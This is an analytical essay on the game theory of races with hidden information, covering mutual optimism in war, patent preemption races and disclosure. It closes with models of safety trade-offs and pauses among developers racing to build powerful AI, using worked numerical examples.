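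War can also happen when nobody is optimistic. If the cost of racing in the signal example rises to 0.25, a side with a good signal expects only 0.45 from a race before considering what the rival will do, which is less than the truce is worth. One equilibrium then has no races. But if the rival races whenever its signal is good, a side with a good signal expects 0.59 from racing against the rivals that hold back, so it should race too. The two sides then race in 79% of pairings, although no type initially preferred a race to a truce (own working). In a similar example in Fey and Ramsay's 2019 paper, war breaks out in eight of nine equally likely pairings, although every type is pessimistic.

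These results show that mutual optimism isn't necessary for war, but it can still cause one. If the racing cost is again 0.05 and both signals become public, two sides with good signals know that their chances are even, so they can keep the truce. Races fall from 79% of pairings to 58%, and the races that disappear are all the ones between two optimists. Showing both signals to only one side wouldn't help, because the other would still be 70% confident of winning and would start the race anyway (own working).

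The remaining races happen because a truce gives each side half, even when one is probably ahead. If signals were public and the two sides could agree on uneven terms, such as 0.85 for the side with the good signal and 0.15 for the other, both would prefer this to racing (own working), and none of these races would need to happen. This supports Fearon's claim that private information can cause conflict, while Fey and Ramsay are right that conflict doesn't require both sides to be optimistic.

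### Optimism in negotiations

Fey and Ramsay also question whether Slantchev and Tarar's model captures mutual optimism. The state that receives the offer knows its exact chance of winning, so it has no uncertainty to be optimistic about. The state that makes the offer counts as optimistic when it is confident enough to risk war, so the model links optimism to war by definition.

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, add that more optimism in this model can mean less war. In the example above, the first state makes the low offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong rival below two thirds. War follows 60% of the time if that chance is 60%, but only 10% of the time if the first state is much more optimistic and puts the chance at 10%.

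The exact link between war and mutual optimism also disappears if the second state has even slight doubts about the first. Fey and Ramsay show that weak states must then sometimes refuse the offer and fight, at least if they interpret unexpectedly high demands reasonably. This criticism is limited because such refusals become very rare as the doubt shrinks.

A stronger objection comes from a version in which both states are equally uncertain and each is equally likely to be weak or strong. Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism as the two sides' expected payoffs from war adding up to more than the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, equal states have even chances, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A strong state then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.3, so mutual optimism requires two strong states. But in every equilibrium,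 a strong state that receives an offer refuses it, even when the offer comes from a weak state (own working, from their conditions). Many of these wars therefore take place without mutual optimism.

A demand can signal strength. Fey and Ramsay find that this can cause war even when both sides are almost completely pessimistic, because a state that is slightly less weak than others wants to distinguish itself by demanding more. A state's strength relative to what its rival expects can matter more than whether the state expects to win.

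### When optimism survives the race

In the signal example under the force rule, two optimists who start a race soon lose their optimism if each can see the other start. Only a side with a good signal would start, so each learns that the other's signal is also good. The two signals cancel out, and each side's estimate of its chance of winning drops to 50%, but only after the race has begun.

If every type races, a side learns nothing from seeing its rival race. Suppose a side that holds back alone loses the whole prize to its rival, as a laboratory might if it paused and its competitor didn't. Racing is then better whatever a side's signal. If its rival races, even a side with a bad signal expects 0.25 from racing and nothing from holding back. If its rival holds back, it wins the whole prize by racing instead of half. In 21% of these races, both sides are 70% confident of winning, and they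 remain so while watching each other race. In another 21%, both put their chances at only 30% but race anyway (own working).

Two competitors can both sincerely and rationally expect to win, even though their confidence has no effect on whether they race. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, because it is common knowledge that both sides are racing but not that both are confident. It is also consistent with the 2007 result, because neither side can secure a truce alone.

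### Other sources of optimism

People can also be optimistic for reasons other than private information. They may start from different priors, trust their own evidence too much or neglect what a rival's choice reveals. The table shows how each would change the signal example. The last column applies the consent rule with a racing cost of 0.05 (own working).

| Source of optimism | Confidence with a good signal | After sharing two good signals | After sharing two bad signals | Races under the consent rule |
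|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information only | 70% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Each side starts out 60% sure that it is ahead | 78% | 60% | 60% | 21% of pairings |
| Each side thinks its own signal is 90% reliable | 90% | 79% | 21% | 21% of pairings |
| Each side neglects what the other's choice reveals | 70% | 50% | 50% | 21% of pairings |

Sharing evidence therefore helps to identify the source of the optimism. It removes optimism that comes from private information. It also prevents races that would occur because a side neglects what the other's choice reveals, since neither side has to infer anything from that choice once the evidence is shared. Some of the optimism that comes from different priors remains. Sides that trust their own signals too much also remain optimistic after sharing good news, but they become too pessimistic after sharing bad news.

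Another test is how often both sides are confident of winning. If each thinks its own signal is 90% reliable, both will be 90% confident in 21% of pairings. But rational sides with a common prior can both be that confident in at most 11% of pairings, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong (own working).

Players' choices alone may not reveal whether they started from different priors or processed information badly. Fey and Ramsay prove that any finite game in which players share a prior but process information badly is equivalent to one in which rational players start from different priors, and vice versa. They prefer to assume faulty reasoning, because different priors leave the source of the disagreement unexplained.

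Neglecting a correlation can also create optimism before either side has made a choice. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) considers wars in which the winner takes both sides' resources. Richer opponents offer a larger prize but are harder to beat. Someone who knows the average prize and the average chance of winning, but overlooks this connection, will overestimate the value of war.

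Suppose each side has resources of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the winner of a war receives the total minus 0.05. A rich side beats a poor one 90% of the time and another rich one 50% of the time. War is worth 0.915 on average to a rich side, which is less than the 1 it already has. A naive rich side ignores the connection between the rival's strength and the prize. It multiplies its average chance of winning, 70%, by the average net prize, 1.45, and gets 1.015, so it prefers war (own working). This error matters only when the size of the prize depends on the rival.

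Evidence that leaders were confident before a war can be misleading, because some may have had other reasons to fight. Fey and Ramsay suggest that German decisions in 1914 may have had more to do with fear of the future than with mutual optimism. They cite Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, who thought Germany should fight Russia while it could still come out fairly well. A state that expects to fall behind may choose war now even if it isn't confident of winning.

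Secret alliances offer a more systematic way to look for mutual optimism, since a state with a secret ally has a reason for confidence that its rival can't see. Using this approach in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Bas and Schub conclude that mutual optimism does contribute to conflict. It is important for any test of this kind to compare pairs in which both states have hidden reasons for confidence with pairs in which only one does. In the signal example under the force rule, both kinds of pair always race.

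## Races to be first when each side sees only its own progress

In the games so far, each side chooses once whether to fight or hold back. A firm with an unfinished invention must choose every day whether to patent or launch what it has, or keep improving it and risk a rival getting there first. Economists call this a preemption game. Any player can end it at any time, and whoever does so first gets the larger payoff.

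### When progress is public, a small lead can settle the race

Suppose two firms are looking for the same discovery. Each pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and the more research it has done, the more likely it is to succeed in the next month. The prize would cover the costs of one firm researching alone, but not those of two firms that both stayed to the end. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues proved in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that if one firm starts even slightly earlier and both can see this, the other drops out immediately.

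The proof works backwards from later stages of the race. As a firm gains experience, it eventually reaches a point where carrying on is worthwhile even if its rival never quits. The firm with the head start gets there first. At that point its rival would still expect to lose money by staying, so the rival would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the one behind has no reason to spend anything on getting that far, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

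A follower needs some prospect of becoming the favourite to stay in the race. If research has two stages, a firm with less experience may, with luck, finish the first stage before its rival, and the former leader may then drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a follower in such a race may leave at once, stay for a limited time or never give up, depending on the costs and the odds.

Delayed information can also keep the follower in the race. In their last model, firms see each other's progress only up to the previous period, and each can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind still drops out, but one that is a single step behind sometimes pays for two steps, because it might draw level before the leader notices.

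Suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 1 and a double step, or sprint, costs 3. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. The follower would sprint and tie if the leader were sure to take a single step. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, but then the leader would not need to sprint. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The leader sprints 40% of the time and otherwise takes a single step, while the follower sprints 40% of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins the prize in 12% of races (own working).

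If the delay is halved, the follower competes only when it is within half a step. As the delay shrinks to nothing, any lead makes the follower quit. A short period of secrecy can therefore keep a close race going, but it doesn't help a firm that is known to be far behind.

### Waiting while the rival's progress is hidden

In the 1983 models, a firm chooses whether to stay in the race. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies a firm that already has something to patent and must decide when to stop improving it. Each firm's invention gains value in jumps of random size that arrive at random times. Research costs a fixed amount per unit of time, and money received later is worth less. The race ends when either firm files for a patent. Until then, each firm knows the value of its own invention, but all it knows about its rival's progress is that the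 rival has not filed.

They look for an equilibrium in which each firm files once its invention is worth more than a threshold that falls over time. Inventions never lose value in the model, so if a rival's invention is below today's threshold, it must also have been below every earlier, higher one. A firm can therefore ignore the history of the race and consider only how valuable the rival's invention is likely to be now, given that it is below today's threshold.

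The longer a rival goes without filing, the closer it is likely to be to filing. At the start, it would need one very large advance to reach the threshold. Much later, it has probably made several advances and is just below the threshold, so almost any further advance would make it file. This growing risk makes a firm willing to file with less progress, and its rival reasons the same way.

The simplest case is one where the winner gets the value of its invention and the loser gets nothing. Suppose each firm makes an advance every two years on average, advances add 1 on average (with an exponential distribution of sizes), research costs 0.1 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Another year of research is worth 0.5 in expected improvements, or 0.4 after costs. By waiting, a firm with an invention worth z gives up 0.1z in interest and also risks losing all of z if the rival files. If the rival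 files at a rate of h per year, the firm should file when

z × (0.1 + h) = 0.4.

The figures in the table come from this formula (own working, from Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations). Those for one and four years are limits, because they leave out the extra risk from the rival's threshold falling.

| Point in the race | Rate at which the rival files, per year | Value at which a firm files |
|---|---|---|
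| No rival | 0 | 4 |
| Start | 0.016 | 3.45 |
| After one year | Above 0.10 | Below 1.94 |
| After four years | Above 0.24 | Below 1.15 |
| In the very long run | 0.5 | 0.67 |

At the start, having a rival has little effect on how valuable an invention must be before a firm files for a patent. By the fourth year, a firm with a rival would file for an invention worth less than a third of the minimum it would have accepted without one.

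Now suppose each firm can see the other's progress, and both plan to file when either invention reaches 4. If both inventions are worth 3.9, almost any further advance will lead both to file at once, each with an even chance of winning. A firm that waits can then expect about 2.2, while filing now would give it 3.9. Both therefore prefer to file at 3.9, which gives each a reason to file at a slightly lower value, and so on down to 0.25, where the expected gain from improving the invention balances the risk of losing it (own working). This is the longest the firms can wait in equilibrium. Filing immediately is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to file should file too.

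When progress is private, a firm has the same fear but cannot tell whether its rival is about to file or has made no progress. At the start, the rival has probably made none, so waiting is fairly safe. Unravelling still happens, but secrecy spreads it over the length of the race, and the threshold never falls below 0.67. In the example, a public race lasts about 1.3 years on average and a private one at least 1.75 (own working).

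### What the comparison assumes

Hopenhayn and Squintani's result depends on a long list of conditions. Most of them are mild, but some would fail in real races.

- The two firms' advances are independent and follow the same probabilities. The distribution of their sizes must also satisfy a technical condition, which common choices such as the exponential do.
- Filing first is always better than filing second by at least some minimum amount, and payoffs have an upper limit. A better winning invention never helps the loser.
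- A firm's own progress is worth at least as much to it if it files first as if it files second, and further progress brings no increasing returns to the firm that files first.
- Research is worth starting, and nobody would want to continue it forever.
- As the winner's invention improves, the loser's payoff falls at a constant or increasing rate, and the loser's own progress becomes no more valuable to it.
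- A firm's own progress adds at least as much to its advantage from filing first as its rival's progress does. The same must hold when the two firms' positions are swapped.

The first four conditions are enough for an equilibrium with a falling threshold. The fifth determines where the threshold starts and ends, and the last is needed for the comparison with public information. The example meets all of them if inventions start with a small positive value and payoffs have a ceiling far above the values in the table.

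The assumption that rivals progress independently is most doubtful in technology races, where they often draw on the same published research. A laboratory that makes a breakthrough should then worry more that its rival has made one too, so secrecy would reassure it less.

The published proof that public races are shorter also appears to have a gap. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that firms in a public race stop waiting by the time their combined progress reaches twice the long-run private threshold. They then treat the average time until the first of two firms reaches a threshold as equal to the average time one firm would take, but the faster of two firms usually gets there sooner. In the example, the limit on combined progress alone would allow public races to last 2.3 years, longer than the 1.75-year minimum for private ones. The conclusion still holds in this example, and whenever the loser's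 payoff doesn't depend on how good the winner's invention is, because each firm's own progress then has to stay below the private threshold (own working). Where the winning invention becomes an industry standard that affects both firms, the conclusion needs another argument.

The evidence from patents is only suggestive. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, when industrial espionage was becoming easier. They also note that mechanical and chemical firms file many patents that attract few citations, while computer and communications firms file fewer patents that attract more. They suggest that researchers in older fields have a better idea of what their competitors can achieve, which makes them file sooner. Changes in patent law could also explain the acceleration, and Hopenhayn and Squintani present their account as an addition to that explanation.

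If the loser's payoff doesn't depend on the winner's invention, firms file earlier than a team maximising their joint profit would, even when each firm's progress is private. Secrecy delays filing, so it brings competitors' timing closer to what a cartel would choose, and the public waits longer to see the technology.

### What silence and exit reveal

In the patent model, a silent rival is probably close to filing. But silence can also be reassuring, if a rival that had made a breakthrough would probably have finished by now. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) includes both effects. In its model, two firms race to develop a product, such as a vaccine. Each can use an existing technology or first look for a faster one, as some vaccine developers did with messenger RNA. Neither firm sees whether the other has found it.

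Suppose finding the new technology takes two years on average, and developing the product with it takes one more. After two years, a rival that has been searching the whole time has a 63% chance of having found the technology. But if nobody has launched the product yet, the chance falls to 39%, because a rival with the technology might well have finished by then. However long the race goes on without a launch, this chance never rises above 50% (own working, from Kim and Poggi's formula). A firm that ignored the fact that nobody had launched would become far too pessimistic about its position.

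A rival's exit means something different when both firms are working on the same uncertain idea. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study a winner-take-all race in which each firm has private information about how quickly the invention is likely to arrive. Each sees only whether the other is still in the race. They find what they call a survivor's curse, in which firms may quit almost simultaneously even when their costs and benefits differ considerably. This doesn't happen when both have the same information.

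Suppose the 70% signals used earlier now indicate whether a shared project is promising or hopeless, and only firms with good signals stay in the race. A firm with a good signal becomes 84% confident that the project is promising if its rival stays, but only 50% confident if its rival leaves. A firm that needs to be 60% confident to continue, even without competition, therefore leaves too (own working). In the 1983 model, a rival's departure leaves the leader with a profitable monopoly. Here, the departure also makes the remaining firm less confident that the project is worth pursuing.

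In a 2007 draft, Moscarini and Squintani add that pessimistic firms leave the race too early. If society is impatient enough for results, these early exits lead to too little total research, whereas models of patent races usually predict too much.

### Learning in private before a launch

A firm may also be unsure whether its own product will work. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, gives the example of two companies developing self-driving cars. Each can pay to keep testing, launch or abandon the project. Testing may produce conclusive good or bad news. Bad news about a hopeless project arrives faster than good news about a sound one, so a company that has heard nothing becomes more optimistic. If bad news takes one year on average and good news takes two, a company that starts out 50% confident that its project is sound will be 73% confident after two years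 without news (own working).

Neither company sees the other's test results or sees the other launch in time to react. A company on its own would test until its confidence reached a fixed level. With a rival, it can't follow such a predictable rule, because the rival would launch just before it did. Bai finds that companies with moderately pessimistic starting beliefs test for a while and then launch at a random moment.

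When both companies start out fairly optimistic, testing can disappear. Each wants to launch just before the other, which pushes launches earlier until no time is left for testing. In equilibrium, both choose at random on the first day between launching and giving up. This equilibrium exists even if tests are free, because the rival could launch first while a company is testing. Companies therefore don't always wait to test, even when their knowledge is private. In the patent model, each firm knows that its rival hasn't filed yet, while in Bai's model a company may already have lost without knowing it.

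Bai compares this with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which rivals always see a launch but may not see an exit. A company that hasn't seen a launch must then consider that its rival may have found a fatal flaw and left quietly. Launching first may mean the company missed that flaw, much as winning an auction may mean the winner bid too much, so companies test for longer.

Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021), in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, model researchers who either share their experimental results or keep them secret. They find that sharing can lead to more experiments and greater welfare in some cases where nobody is sure that a breakthrough is feasible. This reverses Hopenhayn and Squintani's ranking, but the two models concern different information. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, revealing how close a firm is to a patent pushes its rival to file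 sooner. Experimental results also help researchers learn whether the goal can be reached.

### Why a leader might give up its secrecy

These models assume that each firm's progress stays private, but a firm that is ahead may want to prove its lead. In the 1983 race model, a visible lead makes the follower quit. Merely claiming a lead wouldn't have this effect, because weak firms would claim one too, just as states misrepresent their strength before a war. A working demonstration would be more convincing because it is much harder to fake.

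If proof is free and everyone knows that every firm can provide it, secrecy unravels. Take the earlier example, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose a firm's payoff is whatever strength others believe it has. If nobody provides proof, others assume the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by proving its strength. The silent firms now average only 0.25, so those above 0.25 prove theirs. The cut-off keeps halving, as even weak firms prove their strength to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, until only firms at the very bottom stay silent (own working). Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

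As in the compromise game, the strongest of those holding back are the first to stop holding back. But here all firms end up disclosing their progress, and then either the follower leaves or both firms rush to file.

Several things can stop unravelling, including the cost of proof. If proof costs 0.1, the cut-off falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.3 and eventually settles at 0.2. Firms below 0.2 stay silent because proof would cost them more than they would gain from it. If proof costs 0.5 or more, every firm stays silent (own working).

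A firm that proves its strength may also give away its technology. Suppose the rival copies what it sees, so that a firm loses a fixed share of its strength by demonstrating it. If that share is below one half, disclosure still unravels completely, but more slowly. If it is above one half, even the strongest possible firm prefers to be taken for average, so no firm starts the process (own working). The strongest firms have the most to lose from copying, and it is their disclosures that would press the others to disclose.

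Silence is also harder to interpret if some firms cannot prove their strength. If half of all firms lack proof, whatever their strength, the cut-off stops at about 0.41 (own working). A laboratory whose best results come from an unfinished system could be in this position, and its rivals couldn't tell it apart from a weak laboratory.

In the patent-waiting model, each firm wants to look far behind, because its rival will then wait longer before filing. But a firm can't easily prove that it is behind, since showing what it has doesn't rule out that it is hiding something better. Disclosure therefore never starts in that race, even if proof costs nothing.

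### When news of a breakthrough provokes the rival

Kim and Poggi study a race in which a firm changes its plans when it learns it is behind. When research progress is public, firms in the middle range of their model look for the new technology until one finds it. The other then falls back on the old technology because it no longer has time to search. When progress is private, a firm can't see whether its rival has found the new technology, so it doesn't know when to switch.

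In the earlier example, finding the new technology takes two years on average and using it takes one. If the old technology takes four and a half years, a firm that knows its rival already has the new technology has an 18.2% chance of winning if it switches to the old one and a 16.7% chance if it keeps searching. By staying quiet, the leader keeps its rival searching, which raises the leader's own chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points (own working).

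That is a small advantage, so Kim and Poggi ask when it would outweigh the gains from disclosure. A firm can patent the new technology and license it to its rival for a fee. Sharing speeds up development and is always best for the two firms together. But the rival also learns from the patent that it should switch. It can then do better without a licence than if it had not known, so it will pay less for one.

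A firm's choice between patenting a discovery and keeping it secret depends partly on how strongly the law protects firms that independently made the same discovery and kept it secret. Stronger protection makes a patent less valuable, because a rival that already has the technology is more likely to keep the right to use it. It also makes secrecy safer, because a firm is less likely to lose the right to use its own discovery if a rival patents it.

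In the example, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if such a rival would succeed in challenging the patent less than about 86% of the time. If every challenge would succeed, this equilibrium exists only when the prize is less than about 9.6 times the expected cost of developing the product alone with the old technology (my calculation from Kim and Poggi's conditions). For a larger prize, the licence fee no longer makes up for the greater risk of losing the race. If the prize and the legal protection are both large enough, an equilibrium exists in which neither firm discloses anything. Between these cases, Kim and Poggi expect firms to disclose only some of the time.

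A larger prize can slow innovation. Firms do no research for a very small prize, and for a moderate one they do research and share the results. A very large prize can lead them to hide their breakthroughs, so each repeats work the other has finished. A firm then can't infer from its rival's silence that the rival is behind, because firms with the new technology also stay silent.

These results may not hold elsewhere, because Kim and Poggi assume that the old technology is profitable enough to keep both firms in the race, so news of a breakthrough never makes the rival quit. In the 1983 model, such news would make the rival quit. A leader thinking of revealing its progress has to judge how likely its rival is to quit, which depends on whether the rival has another route to the prize.

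### Spending in the missile race

States racing for a weapon are less likely than firms to drop out when they fall behind, because they fear that a rival will become dominant. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999, *International Organization*) gives the example of the American "strategic defense initiative" of the early 1980s, a programme for defence against nuclear missiles. Koubi notes that, had it succeeded, it might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear forces and left the United States dominant. The study relates research spending in the US–Soviet missile race to the position each side thought it held.

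Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds that countries put the most into developing weapons when they are level. The leader outspends the follower, and both increase their efforts when the follower catches up. Firms in the 1983 model with delayed information also work hardest when they are level, but a follower two steps behind spends nothing, while Koubi's follower continues to spend.

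Using perceived positions matters because governments set budgets based on what they believe at the time, and they can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. A researcher who used the true numbers would interpret American spending in those years as an effort to protect a lead, but officials who believed the Air Force would have been trying to catch up.

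Unravelling also failed in this episode. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, Washington should have concluded from Khrushchev's unproven boasts that he had little to show. But the Soviet Union hid its strong programmes as well as its weak ones, so Washington could infer very little from the missing proof.

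## Safety and restraint when the lead is hidden

In the earlier examples where a race could ruin both sides, nobody could change the danger. In practice, a developer can often choose how much danger to accept. Precautions reduce it, but they take time and money that could have gone into moving faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models of dangerous races build on it.

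In the two-team model, each team has a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, and the team with the higher performance wins. The winner then uses its technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η is the "enmity" between the teams, so when η is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

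When both teams know both capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, where η is the enmity between the teams, or 1 if its lead is larger than η. With complete enmity (η = 1), the team behind would give up almost all its safety to win, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 can keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. When enmity is 0.5, the team behind would rather lose safely than win with very little safety, so the same leader can keep a level of 0.6.

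If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but they win only when their rivals are even weaker. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose µ/(2η), also capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster (own working).

| Range of capabilities (µ) | Enmity (η) | Teams know neither capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
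|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information about other teams increases the danger. The last two rows of the table show the same effect. A strong team that can't see its rival's strength assumes it is probably well ahead and takes care, but it cuts corners if it can see that its rival is just as strong.

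In the top row, however, openness reduces the danger. A team with little enmity that learns it is behind has less reason to gamble on winning. At an enmity of 0.5, openness makes the race more dangerous only if µ is above about 1.67. At an enmity of 1, it does so whenever µ is above 1 (own working). The warning about information therefore applies more to bitter rivals whose capabilities could differ widely than to rivals with little enmity.

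More teams also increase the danger. With µ = 2, complete enmity and private capabilities, five teams cause a disaster 67% of the time, compared with 33% for two (own calculation).

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend this model to races in which the lower-performing state can still win. Luck matters less as decisiveness, m, increases. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10 (own calculation).

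Decisiveness matters most when two states are level and know it. Each then chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), up to 1. With complete enmity, the chance of disaster is zero at m = 2, 60% at m = 5 and 80% at m = 10. A large visible gap makes the race much safer. If one state is ahead by 1 when m is 5, the chance of disaster is 17% (own working).

Public information thus makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private only when m exceeds about 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a related paper on the same model, describes this as a limit on the earlier result by Armstrong and colleagues.

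They explain this by what each state gains from cutting corners on safety, which adds less to its chance of winning as luck becomes more important. Two states that can see they are level then become much more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival's position adjusts more slowly, so private races remain dangerous at levels of luck that would make public ones fairly safe.

The formula for private information in the 2023 paper appears to contain a mistake. In the model, a state's chance of winning depends on its performance, but the formula calculates that chance from capability alone, as if every state chose the same level of safety. The difference matters only when luck plays a part, because when the better performer always wins, capability and performance rank the states in the same order.

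With µ = 1.44, complete enmity and m = 4, the published formula gives a 41% chance of disaster under private information and 37% under public information. Solving directly for safety levels that are best replies to each other gives only about 30% under private information, which makes public information more dangerous. Public information is also more dangerous at m = 2, at about 6% compared with 4% for private information (own working). It is therefore unclear whether luck makes openness safer. Low enmity is a better-supported reason to expect openness to help, at least when the better performer always wins.

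Another of their results doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. When the two states' precautions count equally, the 33% chance of disaster in the last row of the table rises to 67% (own calculation).

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave speed a low priority. Sputnik's launch that month showed the United States that it was close behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals didn't start a race in response. These examples fit the idea that visible, close competition speeds up a race, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone cut back on safety.

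The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the US government spent far more on the project. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but by the time of the Trinity test the project's scientists had calculated that this was improbable, so the test is not a clear case of abandoning safety to win.

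### When a pause pays

A developer can also stop altogether. Each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, only if the danger is low enough, so the race is not always the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause often describe.

Suppose a safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −D to everyone. A disaster follows with probability p if either side or both build the technology. If the rival pauses, a side that builds expects (1 − p) − pD. This is negative when p is above 1/(1 + D), so the side should pause too. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for p is 10%.

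If the rival builds, however, pausing doesn't remove the danger and gives up any chance of winning. With these payoffs, a side should therefore pause only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also pause is at least (1 − p)/(pD). The table uses D = 9 (own working).

| Chance of disaster | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

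Each side's estimate of the danger is also private information. A side that puts the danger below 10% will build regardless of what its rival does. A side that puts it at 15% may then build because it fears facing such a rival, much as fear spread from the most aggressive types in the arms-race model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence between two states when one may be ahead. A state that races performs better but has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. There are four possible cases, depending on the gap between the states and how bad a disaster would be: both pause, both race, either of these outcomes is stable and the result depends on trust, or the leader pauses while the follower races. In the last case, the follower races because taking the extra risk is its best hope of catching up.

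Roussel and colleagues suggest that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if states were less certain about the gap between them. Their model assumes that both states know the gap, so this is a conjecture about a possible extension. They describe it as in line with the work of Armstrong and colleagues, but that work concerns how careful teams are while they race, and its result depends on enmity and the range of capabilities.

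The model includes "technological uncertainty", which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the equations, however, it acts as luck, reducing how much a lead affects the chance of winning. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lets two states that are level sustain a pause when the loss from a disaster is 0.8 times the value of a safe win, instead of 1.6 times (own calculation). This result doesn't show what happens when states are unsure who is ahead.

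We can test the conjecture by adding hidden capabilities to their model. Suppose each state is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strong state leads a weak one by 0.2, technological uncertainty is 0.1, and losing is worth nothing. The table shows how bad a disaster must be to keep every state from breaking a shared pause (own working).

| What the states know | Necessary cost of a disaster, relative to a safe win |
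|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1.2 |
| Only their own | 2.2 |
| Both, and they are level | 1.6 |
| Both, and one is ahead | 3.6 |

The conjecture holds for states that don't know even their own capability. When each state knows its own, the effect of secrecy depends on the loss from a disaster. At a loss of 3, secrecy lets every pair pause, while openness would lead a weak state to race against a strong one. At a loss of 2, openness does better, because two weak states could pause if they knew they were level, but under secrecy each fears that it is behind and races.

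### When stopping takes time to detect

In all of these models, each side chooses once and can't respond to its rival. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and respond. Both firms advance at the same speed, and the danger ends once both have stopped for good.

Suppose progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% a year. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by 40% a year, compounded continuously. After about 2.3 years, the risk reaches 50% a year and cancels the gain from further progress. If both firms can see each other, they stop at this point (own calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's formula).

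The argument works backwards from a firm whose rival has already stopped. Once the risk reaches 50%, that firm gains nothing by continuing, so it stops immediately. Its rival can foresee this, so it can stop first without fear of being left far behind. If the rival stopped before the risk reached 50%, the remaining firm would keep going, and the rival would only give away the lead.

In the general model, a firm's gain from progress can also depend on how advanced its rival is. The technology then advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but never past the point where a firm would stop if it mistakenly believed its rival was about to stop too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where firms divide the market according to their relative progress, these limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units of time (own working).

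This argument weakens when news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a long enough delay, each firm prefers to keep racing if its rival does, even though the race is certain to end in disaster.

The delay in detecting a stop may have to be very long, though. Suppose the risk of disaster is 100% a year, so that one arrives after a year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the interest rate is 10%. If both firms stop now, each expects to earn 10 times its current annual profit. If both race until disaster, each expects 1.18 times. Racing for ever is an equilibrium only if detecting a stop takes more than 15 years on average. With a risk of 60% a year, the delay must exceed 7 years (own working). In these examples, a delay of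 a few months would not sustain an endless race between firms that trusted each other to be rational.

Shorter delays cause a smaller problem. The second firm to stop gains a lead by continuing until it learns that the first has stopped, so each would like its rival to stop first. Both may therefore continue past the point where they would have stopped under full observation. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the overshoot is on average at most roughly proportional to the delay.

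### How much trust a pause needs

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or committed to racing forever, and that only the firm itself knows which. A rival that appears to be racing may be committed, or it may have stopped without anyone noticing.

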